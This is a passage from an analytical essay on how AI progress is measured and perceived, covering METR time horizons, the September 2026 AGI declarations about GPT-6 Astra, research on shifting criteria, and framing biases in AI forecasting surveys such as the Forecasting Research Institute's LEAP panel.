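People who followed the numbers rather than a name also had very high expectations. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that horizons might reach eight hours by then, three and a half times GPT-5's horizon. A commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80 percent reliability as strong evidence against the forecast *AI 2027*, whose curve put that figure at four hours by the end of the year. These readers were disappointed because they compared GPT-5's results with forecasts of faster growth.

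The same commenter expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year. By December, METR had measured a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, more than twice GPT-5's, although it was named like a half-step upgrade. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than double that, though very uncertain. Some of the largest gains may therefore have come from releases whose names changed very little.

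Many users may not have noticed an improvement because their own tasks didn't reveal one. METR's curve gives a rough idea of why. If its slope *β* is 1, a convenient value for the arithmetic, the chance that a model with horizon *h* completes a task that takes a person time *t* is *h*/(*h* + *t*). Then:

| Length of task for a person | GPT-4 (5 minutes) | GPT-5 (137 minutes) | A model with a 27-hour horizon |
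|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 83% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 20 minutes | 20% | 87% | 99% |
| 8 hours | 1% | 22% | 77% |

GPT-4 answered one-minute questions well most of the time and GPT-5 nearly always did, while both usually failed at day-long projects. Users would have seen a dramatic difference only on tasks in between. Success also depended on more than a task's length. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A user whose tasks were all like the ones it failed would have had no reason to think GPT-5 was good at two-hour tasks.

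METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal AI use. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If ordinary work resembles this internal work, people who report modest progress may be describing their own experience accurately.

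Some of the anger about GPT-5 had little to do with capability. People were upset that OpenAI had withdrawn older models they liked, and it soon brought GPT-4o back. Even judging GPT-5 on capability alone would have been hard. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling a model a big leap or a small increment requires a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that AI has no such scale. The factor of 27 compares task lengths, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5 was 27 times better or that a disappointed user had misjudged it.

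### Whether people would have done better without levels

Capability levels can only mislead people who use them, and the public has never seen DeepMind's table, so the table is unlikely to have shaped public views of AI progress. The term "AGI" is a more plausible cause, because people who ask only whether AGI has arrived will get the same answer from most experts year after year.

But people who follow continuous measures also fall behind. In January 2026 Cotra, a specialist in AI forecasting, predicted that the best horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, those forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Cotra had the chart and understood how METR made it, and no level was hiding anything. (The November figure of 27 hours turned out to be close to the original forecast,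 though it came from the new tasks.)

Doubling is hard to follow in any format. A British technology entrepreneur described it as "nothing, nothing, nothing, everything" in Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*. A horizon gains only five minutes when it doubles from five minutes to ten, but it gains 13.5 hours when it doubles from 13.5 hours to 27, about as much as in all the earlier doublings combined. Someone waiting for AI to do a day's work would have seen little change for years and then a great deal in a few months.

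Tests can also hide progress when their tasks are too easy for the newest models. In the table above, a test made only of one-minute tasks would give GPT-5 99 percent and the 27-hour model 99.9, so twelvefold growth in the horizon would add less than one point. METR had the same problem with longer tasks. The tasks behind its original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and even after expanding the set in January, METR acknowledged that it had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. As of its May update, the chart had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. For part of 2026, the best public measure could barely separate the leading models, and removing every level from public discussion wouldn't have changed that.

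Levels therefore seem to be a minor cause of the public's failure to follow AI progress, and perhaps not a cause at all for people who never check a chart. The case against levels is stronger when someone has to act on a label. If an official had planned to review the rules when DeepMind announced Competent AGI, that plan would not have triggered a review between 2023 and 2025, while the best time horizon rose from minutes to hours. Regular re-rating, with the share of tasks at each level printed beside the overall rating, would have shown the official some of that progress.

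Polls could measure how far behind people are, but the usual questions don't. Somebody who says that AI is developing too fast may have noticed rapid improvement or may distrust the companies. A better survey would list tasks of known difficulty and ask which the best AI can do today. Researchers could then estimate how out of date each person's picture of AI is. In November 2026, a person who believed that AI managed one-hour software tasks about half the time, and seldom anything longer, would have been about 20 months out of date. If researchers sent some participants regular news about levels and others a chart, and repeated the survey a year later, they could see which group had fallen further behind.

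## Why criteria shift when a level is reached

If a criterion stays the same, it can show people how far AI has come even after they have grown used to the progress. But people who doubt AI have a reputation for changing the criterion when a machine meets it, by deciding that the task didn't take intelligence after all. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between human and machine after each advance, such as the programs that won at chess and Go, to keep the two apart. The leading AI companies now try to erase that boundary. People can therefore lower criteria as well as raise them, and either change misleads anyone who relies on the level.

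### The September 2026 declarations

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. "I think it might be about this model," he said, according to Fried. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thought it had come in bits and pieces. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI had at first imagined a point that everyone would recognise. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's official launch posts listed test results and did not use the term AGI.

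Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI".

Huang had already declared AGI in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, reported that nobody could agree on what that meant. Huang's criterion in March was the ability to create a $1 billion company, but Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that he didn't mention it when he declared AGI again in September. TechSpot (2026) adds that his evidence had also changed, from the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw to the launch of Astra. The two declarations conflict, because if AGI had arrived by March, Astra can't have brought it in September.

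The best evidence for Astra came from ARC Prize's puzzle games, where it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the puzzles. ARC Prize nevertheless wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said that the evidence was still lacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize had announced when it launched the test that a top score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard after seeing the result. It treats the games as something any AGI should be able to solve, so solving them removes only one objection to calling a system AGI.

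ARC Prize got a forecast wrong. Before the launch, it expected AI to need many more actions than people even once it could solve the games, so efficiency would still separate AI from people. It reported that Astra had reached human-level efficiency, and it is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself.

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with criteria that researchers had proposed, since neither Brockman nor Huang had named one. The Next Web says Brockman used an OpenAI definition, "systems generally smarter than humans", but that phrase doesn't specify a test. The comparison was incomplete. For Turing's imitation game, the AGI Society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra on some of the other proposed abilities. OpenAI's own results for Astra ranged from 97.6 percent on a set of very hard mathematics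 problems to 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, because a stronger internal model had produced it.

### Defending what makes people special

One reason people may raise a criterion is that they want to remain different from machines. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, social psychologists at Stanford, became interested in this when the program AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. People discussing its victories often seemed defensive and turned to what AI still couldn't do.

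*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how researchers tested the idea. They listed 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, while the other ten seemed distinctive to people, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. The researchers then gave about 800 people an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and asked how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. In another experiment, just telling people that AI was improving had the same effect. The project comprised five studies and 5,111 people.

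A reliable effect in samples this large can still be small, because 400 people per group are enough to detect an effect half the size of the lake-chart effect.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade logic, language and the other shared attributes, but this didn't happen. If people treat AGI the same way, they will still require reasoning once machines can reason, and they will add other requirements, perhaps humour or the ability to form relationships.

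The study doesn't show that they do, because its question was about people. Someone can consider love essential to being human without requiring it of an AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now either mean superintelligence or are asking whether the system is conscious or has a soul. His remark is the nearest thing to a link, but it is one executive's impression. The experiments are also old for this field. In their summary for SPSP, a society of personality and social psychologists, Santoro and Monin say that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024) found that language models didn't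 shift people's judgments of what is uniquely human in the same direction for every attribute.

In a more direct experiment, researchers would ask people to list what they require of an AGI, show half of them a system that meets those requirements, and then let everyone revise their lists.

### Concepts that drift with the examples

People can also change a criterion without meaning to. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed Harvard students 1,000 dots ranging from very purple to very blue, one at a time for half a second each, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the rest, that share began to fall after 200 dots and reached 6 percent by dot 351. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while those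 who saw a constant mixture hadn't changed.

The drift occurred even when the researchers told students beforehand that blue dots would become rarer, and also when they asked students to be consistent and promised $10 to the five who managed it best. When blue dots became more common, rising from 6 to 50 percent, students became stricter about what counted as blue. The samples were small (21 students in the first study and 91 in the largest dot study), but the researchers found the same pattern when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals unethical.

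One explanation is that people notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate. Suppose a student used to say "blue" to half the dots and wanted to keep doing so after the change. The student would have to accept all the dots from the blue half of the range and a share *q* of those from the purple half, where

0.06 + 0.94*q* = 0.50.

This gives *q* ≈ 0.47, so full compensation would turn nearly half of the purple range blue.

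As AI improves, impressive results become more common, which might make people harder to impress, and failures become rarer, which might make people count smaller failures. Either change would make AGI seem further away. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia who thinks AI is not yet AGI, told Roytburg that he asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Hardly anyone would have held that against a chatbot in 2022. Still, needing supervision is a real limitation, and Halperin may always have expected an AGI to work without it.

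Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that the drift depends on whether people learn if they were right. When blue dots became rare and participants got no feedback, they called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as before. When the software told them after every dot whether they were right, they called fewer of them blue. In both cases, their cut point for calling a dot blue moved, while their ability to tell the colours apart barely changed.

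Judging whether a system is AGI is like the version of the experiment without corrections, since there are no established correct answers to check against. But feedback would not necessarily solve the problem, because in Lyu and colleagues' results it reversed the drift instead of stopping it. A safer remedy is to have software apply a written scoring rule so that nobody has to judge each new system afresh, although people would still choose the rule.

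### When passing a test proves too little

People sometimes change a criterion because they have learned it was a bad one. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

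In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman reached that standard at an event in London by fooling a third of its judges. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its odd English and its ignorance. Few people concluded that it could think. Playing a character still makes a difference for far better programs. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, questioners took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time with instructions to play a character, and 36 percent without them.

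A little probability theory shows why it was reasonable to demand more after Goostman. By Bayes' rule, a pass changes the odds that a machine has the ability in question as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | ability) / P(pass | no ability).

Suppose machines with a certain ability pass a test for it 95 percent of the time. Someone who thinks that only one in a hundred machines without the ability would pass should multiply the odds that a machine has it by 95 when it passes. If they then see a weak program pass and conclude that half of the machines without the ability would, they should multiply the odds by only 1.9. They still care about the same ability, but they have learned that the test is poor evidence of it.

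This reasoning discredits the test but isn't evidence against any particular system that passes it. GPT-4.5 could also translate and write software, and those abilities need to be judged separately. The Stratechery interviewer takes it as obvious that AI learned to talk like a human long ago and asks whether AGI should instead require a model that keeps learning. This new criterion was introduced after systems had met the old one. Whether it is fair depends on what a system can't do without continued learning. Brockman replied that a model that writes notes to itself has gone surprisingly far without it.

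In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus apply the same kind of argument to recent claims of AGI. They think people who make these claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with the real-world flexibility that has historically been central to the idea of general intelligence. The objection is strong for any test whose questions resemble a model's training data. It is weaker for correct solutions to open problems in mathematics, which they also mention, because nobody had an answer for the model to copy. For those solutions, a sceptic has to argue that mathematics is only one field.

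### Who gains from an early or late declaration

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called Huang's post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". Nvidia had a financial interest in the question. According to The Next Web, it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, and the 400,000 further chips that Huang promised in the post are future sales. Crusoe, which borrows to build data centres, can make a stronger case to lenders if one of its sites produced the first AGI.

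Other parties gain from a late declaration of AGI. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) observes that with an economic definition of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, a company can say that AGI is far off when it wants to avoid regulation and that it is arriving when it wants to raise money. OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft attached legal consequences to the date of a declaration. Critics also have stakes. Marcus has a bet on the outcome, and ARC Prize exists to measure the gap that remains before AGI.

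It is much harder to show that such interests change what people say. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting voluntary slowdowns, though his employer stood to gain from excitement about Astra. The declarations didn't visibly help Nvidia's shares, which fell 0.3 percent after the one in March and 2 percent on the first trading day after the one in September. The computing company CoreWeave rose 15 percent that day, but an analyst told Roytburg that investors were responding to OpenAI's having the best model again. Huang may still have hoped that the declarations would raise Nvidia's share price.

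Interests can also influence which published criterion a person picks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. Marcus had helped write the definition of AGI based on a well-educated adult, yet he answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. One task is to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, which very few well-educated adults could do. But Marcus and Brundage made the bet at the end of 2024, before the definition appeared and long before Astra, so Marcusechose the harder of two criteria he already had rather than inventing a new one.

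The consultancy Forrester assessed Astra using criteria it had published in August 2025. The lowest of its four levels, "competent AGI", requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which is far less than most definitions of AGI require. Forrester judged that Astra had only just met this level, and offered clients a session on how to prepare. Marcus's criteria were also published before Astra existed, but the two sets lead to opposite conclusions about Astra. Publishing criteria in advance does little to prevent shifting standards if people can choose among several sets after seeing the results.

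### Disagreement near a vague boundary

The dispute over Astra may not require any of these explanations. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has replied to complaints about the term that people disagree more about a vague destination as they get closer to it. Travellers driving from Amsterdam to the Alps agree on the direction, but in the foothills they start to argue about whether they have arrived. Their disagreement does not mean that the Alps are not real, or that any of them has changed their mind about what the Alps are.

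The same thing happens if everyone has a fixed definition of AGI but the definitions differ. Let *F* be the share of people whose definition the best current system meets. The chance that two people picked at random disagree about whether AGI has arrived is

2*F*(1 − *F*).

When 2 percent of people think AGI has arrived, two people chosen at random disagree about 4 percent of the time. At 50 percent, they disagree half the time, and at 98 percent, they are back to disagreeing about 4 percent of the time. Steady improvement in AI would therefore produce a long quiet period, then intense argument, then quiet again, even if nobody acted in bad faith.

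Some participants do seem to have kept their definitions. Agüera y Arcas argued in 2023 that language models were already AGIs, and told Musser the same in September 2026. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system should learn better than people do from far less reading. Models trained on most of the internet would not meet that requirement, however well they performed.

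If Irving's explanation is right, each person's requirements for AGI should stay the same from year to year while total disagreement rises and eventually falls. If people are moving the goalposts, their requirements should change, mostly soon after a system has met them, and the disagreement might never end. Pollsters could find out which is happening by asking the same people every year which feats on a fixed list they would require of an AGI.

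### Whether several levels resist the shift

With only two levels, AGI and not yet AGI, moving the cut point past a system reverses the whole verdict. With more levels, moving one cut point changes a system's rating by only one level. Someone who thinks Competent is too low a standard for AGI can also say that AGI begins at Expert without changing the system's rating.

Aguilera Briones, a researcher in business administration in Mexico, gives DeepMind's levels credit for this. He scores definitions of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria, one of which is procedural stability. To do well on it, a definition must set its threshold in advance, keep a record of changes, leave older results interpretable, and apply changes only to future results. He gives DeepMind's scheme a partial score, because it resists an all-or-nothing shift but has no established procedure for revising its levels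 or choosing its benchmarks. Those decisions remain at the authors' discretion. (He did all the scoring himself, and says that independent raters still need to test the method.)

The discretion matters because some revisions move every cut point at once. In the earlier example with ten tests, changing only the required share of tests moved a system from Expert to Emerging, and DeepMind has never fixed that share. Its researchers could therefore lower a rival's model by two levels, or raise their own, without changing the published definitions. Nothing suggests they have done so, and Aguilera Briones says that having a stake in the verdict is not evidence of a motive.

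He treats who may revise a criterion and how stable it is as separate questions. For each definition, he asks who wrote it, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change it and what they must disclose. ARC Prize's replacement of its first test with a harder second one shows why he separates them. He considers the revision exemplary because ARC Prize announced it, explained it and applied it only to later results. But it still made progress harder to follow, because scores on the two tests aren't comparable.

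By Irving's reasoning, a scheme with five cut points could produce five periods of dispute instead of one. Each dispute should matter less, unless a law or contract depends on that level.

### Telling a correction from an evasion

To judge whether a change of criterion is justified, it helps to know whether people set the criterion before the results came in, what they said passing it would predict, and whether that prediction failed. If a system passes and then can't do what people predicted, the test was faulty and they should replace it. If the prediction holds and they demand more anyway, they are evading the result. If nobody made a prediction, the criterion was only a label, and changing it can't be right or wrong in this sense.

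| Criterion | Fixed beforehand? | What passing would predict | Did the prediction fail? | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | yes, in 1950 | the machine can think | yes, with Eugene Goostman | justified correction |
| ARC Prize's third test | yes | progress, but not AGI | no | criterion unchanged |
| Huang's $1 billion company | yes, in March 2026 | AI can build a large business | nobody has checked | dropped without a reason |
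| Brockman's "AGI era" | no | nothing specific | cannot fail | no criterion to move |

The prediction must be about something testers can check fairly soon. Suppose a system reached Expert AGI without the job displacement that Morris and colleagues expected around that level. The criterion might be too easy, but employers might also be slow to adopt the system, so the result wouldn't justify raising the cut point.

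New tasks from the same kinds of work would make a better check. Suppose a scheme rates a system Expert if it reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 80 of 100 published tasks, and its authors predict that such a system will do equally well on 100 secret tasks. If the tasks are independent, the standard error is 4 points, so a score below about 72 would be strong evidence that developers had tuned the system to the published tasks, and the authors should change the test. If the system scores 79 and a critic still thinks an expert should also be able to learn on the job, the critic can propose this as the criterion for a new level and leave the old level unchanged.

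## How named levels affect forecasts

A fixed criterion gives forecasters something definite to predict. Most AI forecasts in the news give dates for a named level, such as AGI by 2027 or a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. Asking the question this way may lead forecasters to favor an option that the question describes, or to spread their probabilities too evenly over the options listed. Even forecasters with neither bias will give very different dates for different milestones.

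### Anchors, partitions and the choice of milestone

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. People then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among those who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65.

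Unlike a wheel of fortune, which has no bearing on the United Nations, the labels in a survey about AI may be informative. When experts label a scenario "slow progress", a respondent may reasonably infer that the experts expect at least that much progress. Leaning toward that scenario could then be sensible if the people who wrote the survey know more than the respondent does.

Partition dependence is a bias in probability judgments that comes from how a question divides up the possibilities. In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, which suggests two possibilities. They asked others how likely it was that the week's hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The event is the same, but answers to the first wording leaned toward 1/2 and answers to the second toward 1/7. Fox and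 Robert Clemen reported five further studies in 2005 and proposed that people start by giving every listed option an equal probability and then adjust too little. People who knew more about a subject showed less of the bias, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

A simple version of this idea is

stated probability = (1 − *λ*) × own belief + *λ* × *k*/*n*,

where *n* is the number of options, *k* is how many of them count as the event, and *λ* is the strength of the pull toward equal shares. Take a forecaster who privately gives a 10 percent chance that AI will have reached Expert AGI by some date, and set *λ* at 0.3 for illustration:

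| Options offered | Share that counts as Expert or above | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging, Competent, Expert or above | 1 of 3 | 17% |
| Expert or above, yes or no | 1 of 2 | 22% |
| All five levels from Emerging to Superhuman | 3 of 5 | 25% |

DeepMind's scheme has three levels at Expert or above, so a survey that listed them separately would make high capability look more likely than a survey that combined them.

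The choice of milestone can mislead people even when every forecaster is unbiased. If journalists only ask when AI will be able to do every job, readers will see a distant date and may conclude that little will change before then. Wording the question better wouldn't help if it still asked about the same milestone.

### Every task and every occupation

A survey of AI researchers in October 2023 shows how much wording can matter. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation. Both questions concerned what would be feasible, whether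 or not anyone adopted it. The years by which the combined forecasts gave each milestone a 50 percent chance were far apart, as they had been in two earlier surveys:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This is odd, because occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it 69 years later.

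Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. Respondents may have seen the milestones as less closely connected than logic suggests. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs.

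The gap is evidence that forecasts are sensitive to wording, but not specifically of anchoring. Anchoring requires the question to show forecasters a number or option, and neither milestone came with a date that the other lacked. To test for anchoring, the researchers would have had to keep the milestone the same and vary a number shown with it.

They did something close to that for a different purpose. Half of the respondents saw fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave the probability that a milestone would have arrived by each. The other half saw fixed probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and gave a year for each. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities. A pull toward the 50-year figure might explain the later dates. Partition dependence alone would not explain them. The three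 years divide the future into four periods, and giving each period a quarter of the probability would put the 50 percent point at 20 years.

Changing the answer format doubled the predicted wait for the same milestone. Anyone comparing two surveys of AGI dates needs to check the answer format as well as the definition of AGI.

### Three futures and no "none of these"

Researchers have argued most openly about anchoring in AI forecasts over a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts regular questions to AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The first round, in the summer of 2025, described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. They were levels in all but name:

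| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | about half of those that take a person 8 hours | almost all of those that take up to 5 days | no human freelancer does better |
| Fiction | respectable short stories | novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | novels fit for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help | do the same in any American home, as fast as most people | do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

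Respondents could not choose "none of these". The institute published the results in November 2025 and wrote that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance and slow progress a 28 percent chance.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that even the slow scenario was very ambitious, amounting to "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Someone who expected AI to stall had to choose it anyway. The label "slow" might also lead respondents to treat that scenario as the lowest sensible forecast and adjust upwards from there. Bouchard would have made the lowest scenario one in which AI more or less stagnates until 2031.

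Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Murphy trusted the panel to understand this, and said that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that other questions in it allowed for very low progress. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that if most experts had found "slow" wildly optimistic, they would have given it more than 28 percent. But Tereick agreed that the question might have included an option for progress slower than all three scenarios.

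Bouchard answered that a low figure can't rule out anchoring, because anchoring would also produce a low figure. If the experts had given "slow" 95 percent, Tereick could have said that they had seen through the framing. Only a second version of the question, with different scenarios, could show how much the descriptions mattered. Both Bouchard's charge and Tereick's defence needed that test, and nobody ran it, so the dispute established only that the question could have anchored people.

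The best evidence that such effects can be large comes from an earlier survey by the same institute, which in 2023 asked people for the probability of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered as a percentage gave a median of 5 percent. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Murphy regarded this as a problem of measuring very small probabilities, not of how a question describes its options, and it would be a mistake to expect an effect that large for a scenario near 25 percent. The two versions also differed in answer format, so the examples may not have caused all of the difference.

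Partition dependence probably had a modest effect. Suppose the 23 percent for rapid progress already includes a pull of *λ* = 0.3 toward an equal one-third share. The underlying belief is then about 19 percent, and adding a fourth option such as "slower than all of these" would have lowered the stated figure only to 21 percent. Anchoring on the content of the scenarios could have had a much larger effect, or none.

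Whether the "slow" scenario was too ambitious is a separate question. Bouchard thought it was, but the last year of progress in software suggests otherwise. Public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks by November 2026, well past the eight hours in the slow scenario and four years ahead of its date. This comparison is rough because freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks. The criticism fits household robots better. Bouchard noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected a reliable one in mid-2032, later than the slow scenario assumed. A scenario that combines software, novels and household robots can be far too slow for some capabilities and too fast for others, and respondents who have to pick one scenario can't express that.

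### Predicting the panel instead of the world

Bouchard also noticed a second problem, which titotal (2025) worked out in full in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. The survey had asked what percentage of the panelists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030. The published figure of 23 percent was therefore a predicted share of votes, but the report presented it as the probability of rapid progress.

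Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability *P*. If it happens, a share *r* of the panel will call it rapid, and if it doesn't, a smaller share *m* will call it rapid by mistake. The institute scored answers by squared error, which rewards forecasters for giving the expected share:

answer = *P* × *r* + (1 − *P*) × *m*.

In titotal's example the panel has 57 members, of whom 49 would recognise rapid progress and 13 would report it when it hadn't happened. An expert who gives it a 23 percent chance should then predict about 21 votes, or 37 percent of the panel. (The post itself gives 35 percent.)

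It is more useful to run the formula backwards and ask what an answer of 23 percent implies:

| Votes for "rapid" if it happens | Votes for "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 86% | 10% | 17% |
| 60% | 0% | 38% |

The answer equals the probability only if the expert trusts every panelist to judge correctly. The three experts in the table hold quite different views about AI, but the survey would record them as agreeing.

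Some panelists probably answered the simpler question anyway. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what panelists were being asked. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, had cited the result to Bouchard as expert opinion and then admitted misreading the question. titotal concluded that nobody can now tell which question the respondents thought they were answering.

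The institute asked about votes because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. That lets the institute score the forecasts and pay for accuracy. Ezra Karger, another coauthor of the report, added that the question separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from how that panelist expects the group to vote. Karger also objected that the error affected one question out of 18 and that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's main findings. titotal accepted this but replied that few of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and that people were most likely to quote the figure from the affected question.

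The institute first promised to add that each scenario was only the best match of the three. By 2 December 2025 it had also changed the report to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario. That wording is accurate, but newspapers seem unlikely to print it.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) later reused the scenarios in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, but asked for the probability that a panel of experts would choose each one most often. This question does ask for a probability, but the answer still depends on both the state of AI and the panel's ability to judge it. On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6 percent, moderate 47.4 and rapid 14.0. These figures can't show how the new wording affected forecasts, because the respondents were not the same people as in the earlier survey.

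The new questionnaire also showed respondents numbers that could have influenced their answers, which is much closer to Tversky and Kahneman's wheel. Before answering, they read that an earlier panel had predicted shares of 29.8 percent for slow, 47.9 for moderate and 22.3 for rapid. The economists' average was within a point of the earlier figure for the moderate scenario and eight points below it for rapid. They may have ignored the numbers, or seeing them may have raised an even lower estimate for rapid. A comparison group that hadn't seen the numbers would have shown which explanation was right.

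### AGI dates and time horizons in the June 2026 wave

The panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included questions about both a named level and a continuous measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance of a date before 2039 and a 25 percent chance of one after 2065.

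People can easily leave out the condition when they repeat the date. If the remaining 20 percent counts as "not before 2100", the overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent. Interpolating between 2050 and 2065 suggests this happens around 2057.

To count as AGI, a system had to beat the 90th percentile of professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But a footnote on the same page describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. On DeepMind's scale, the first standard is Expert and the second is Superhuman, two levels higher. Readers can't be sure which standard the date of 2050 refers to.

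The time-horizon questions were much more concrete. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80 percent reliability was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the growth that the panel expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks.

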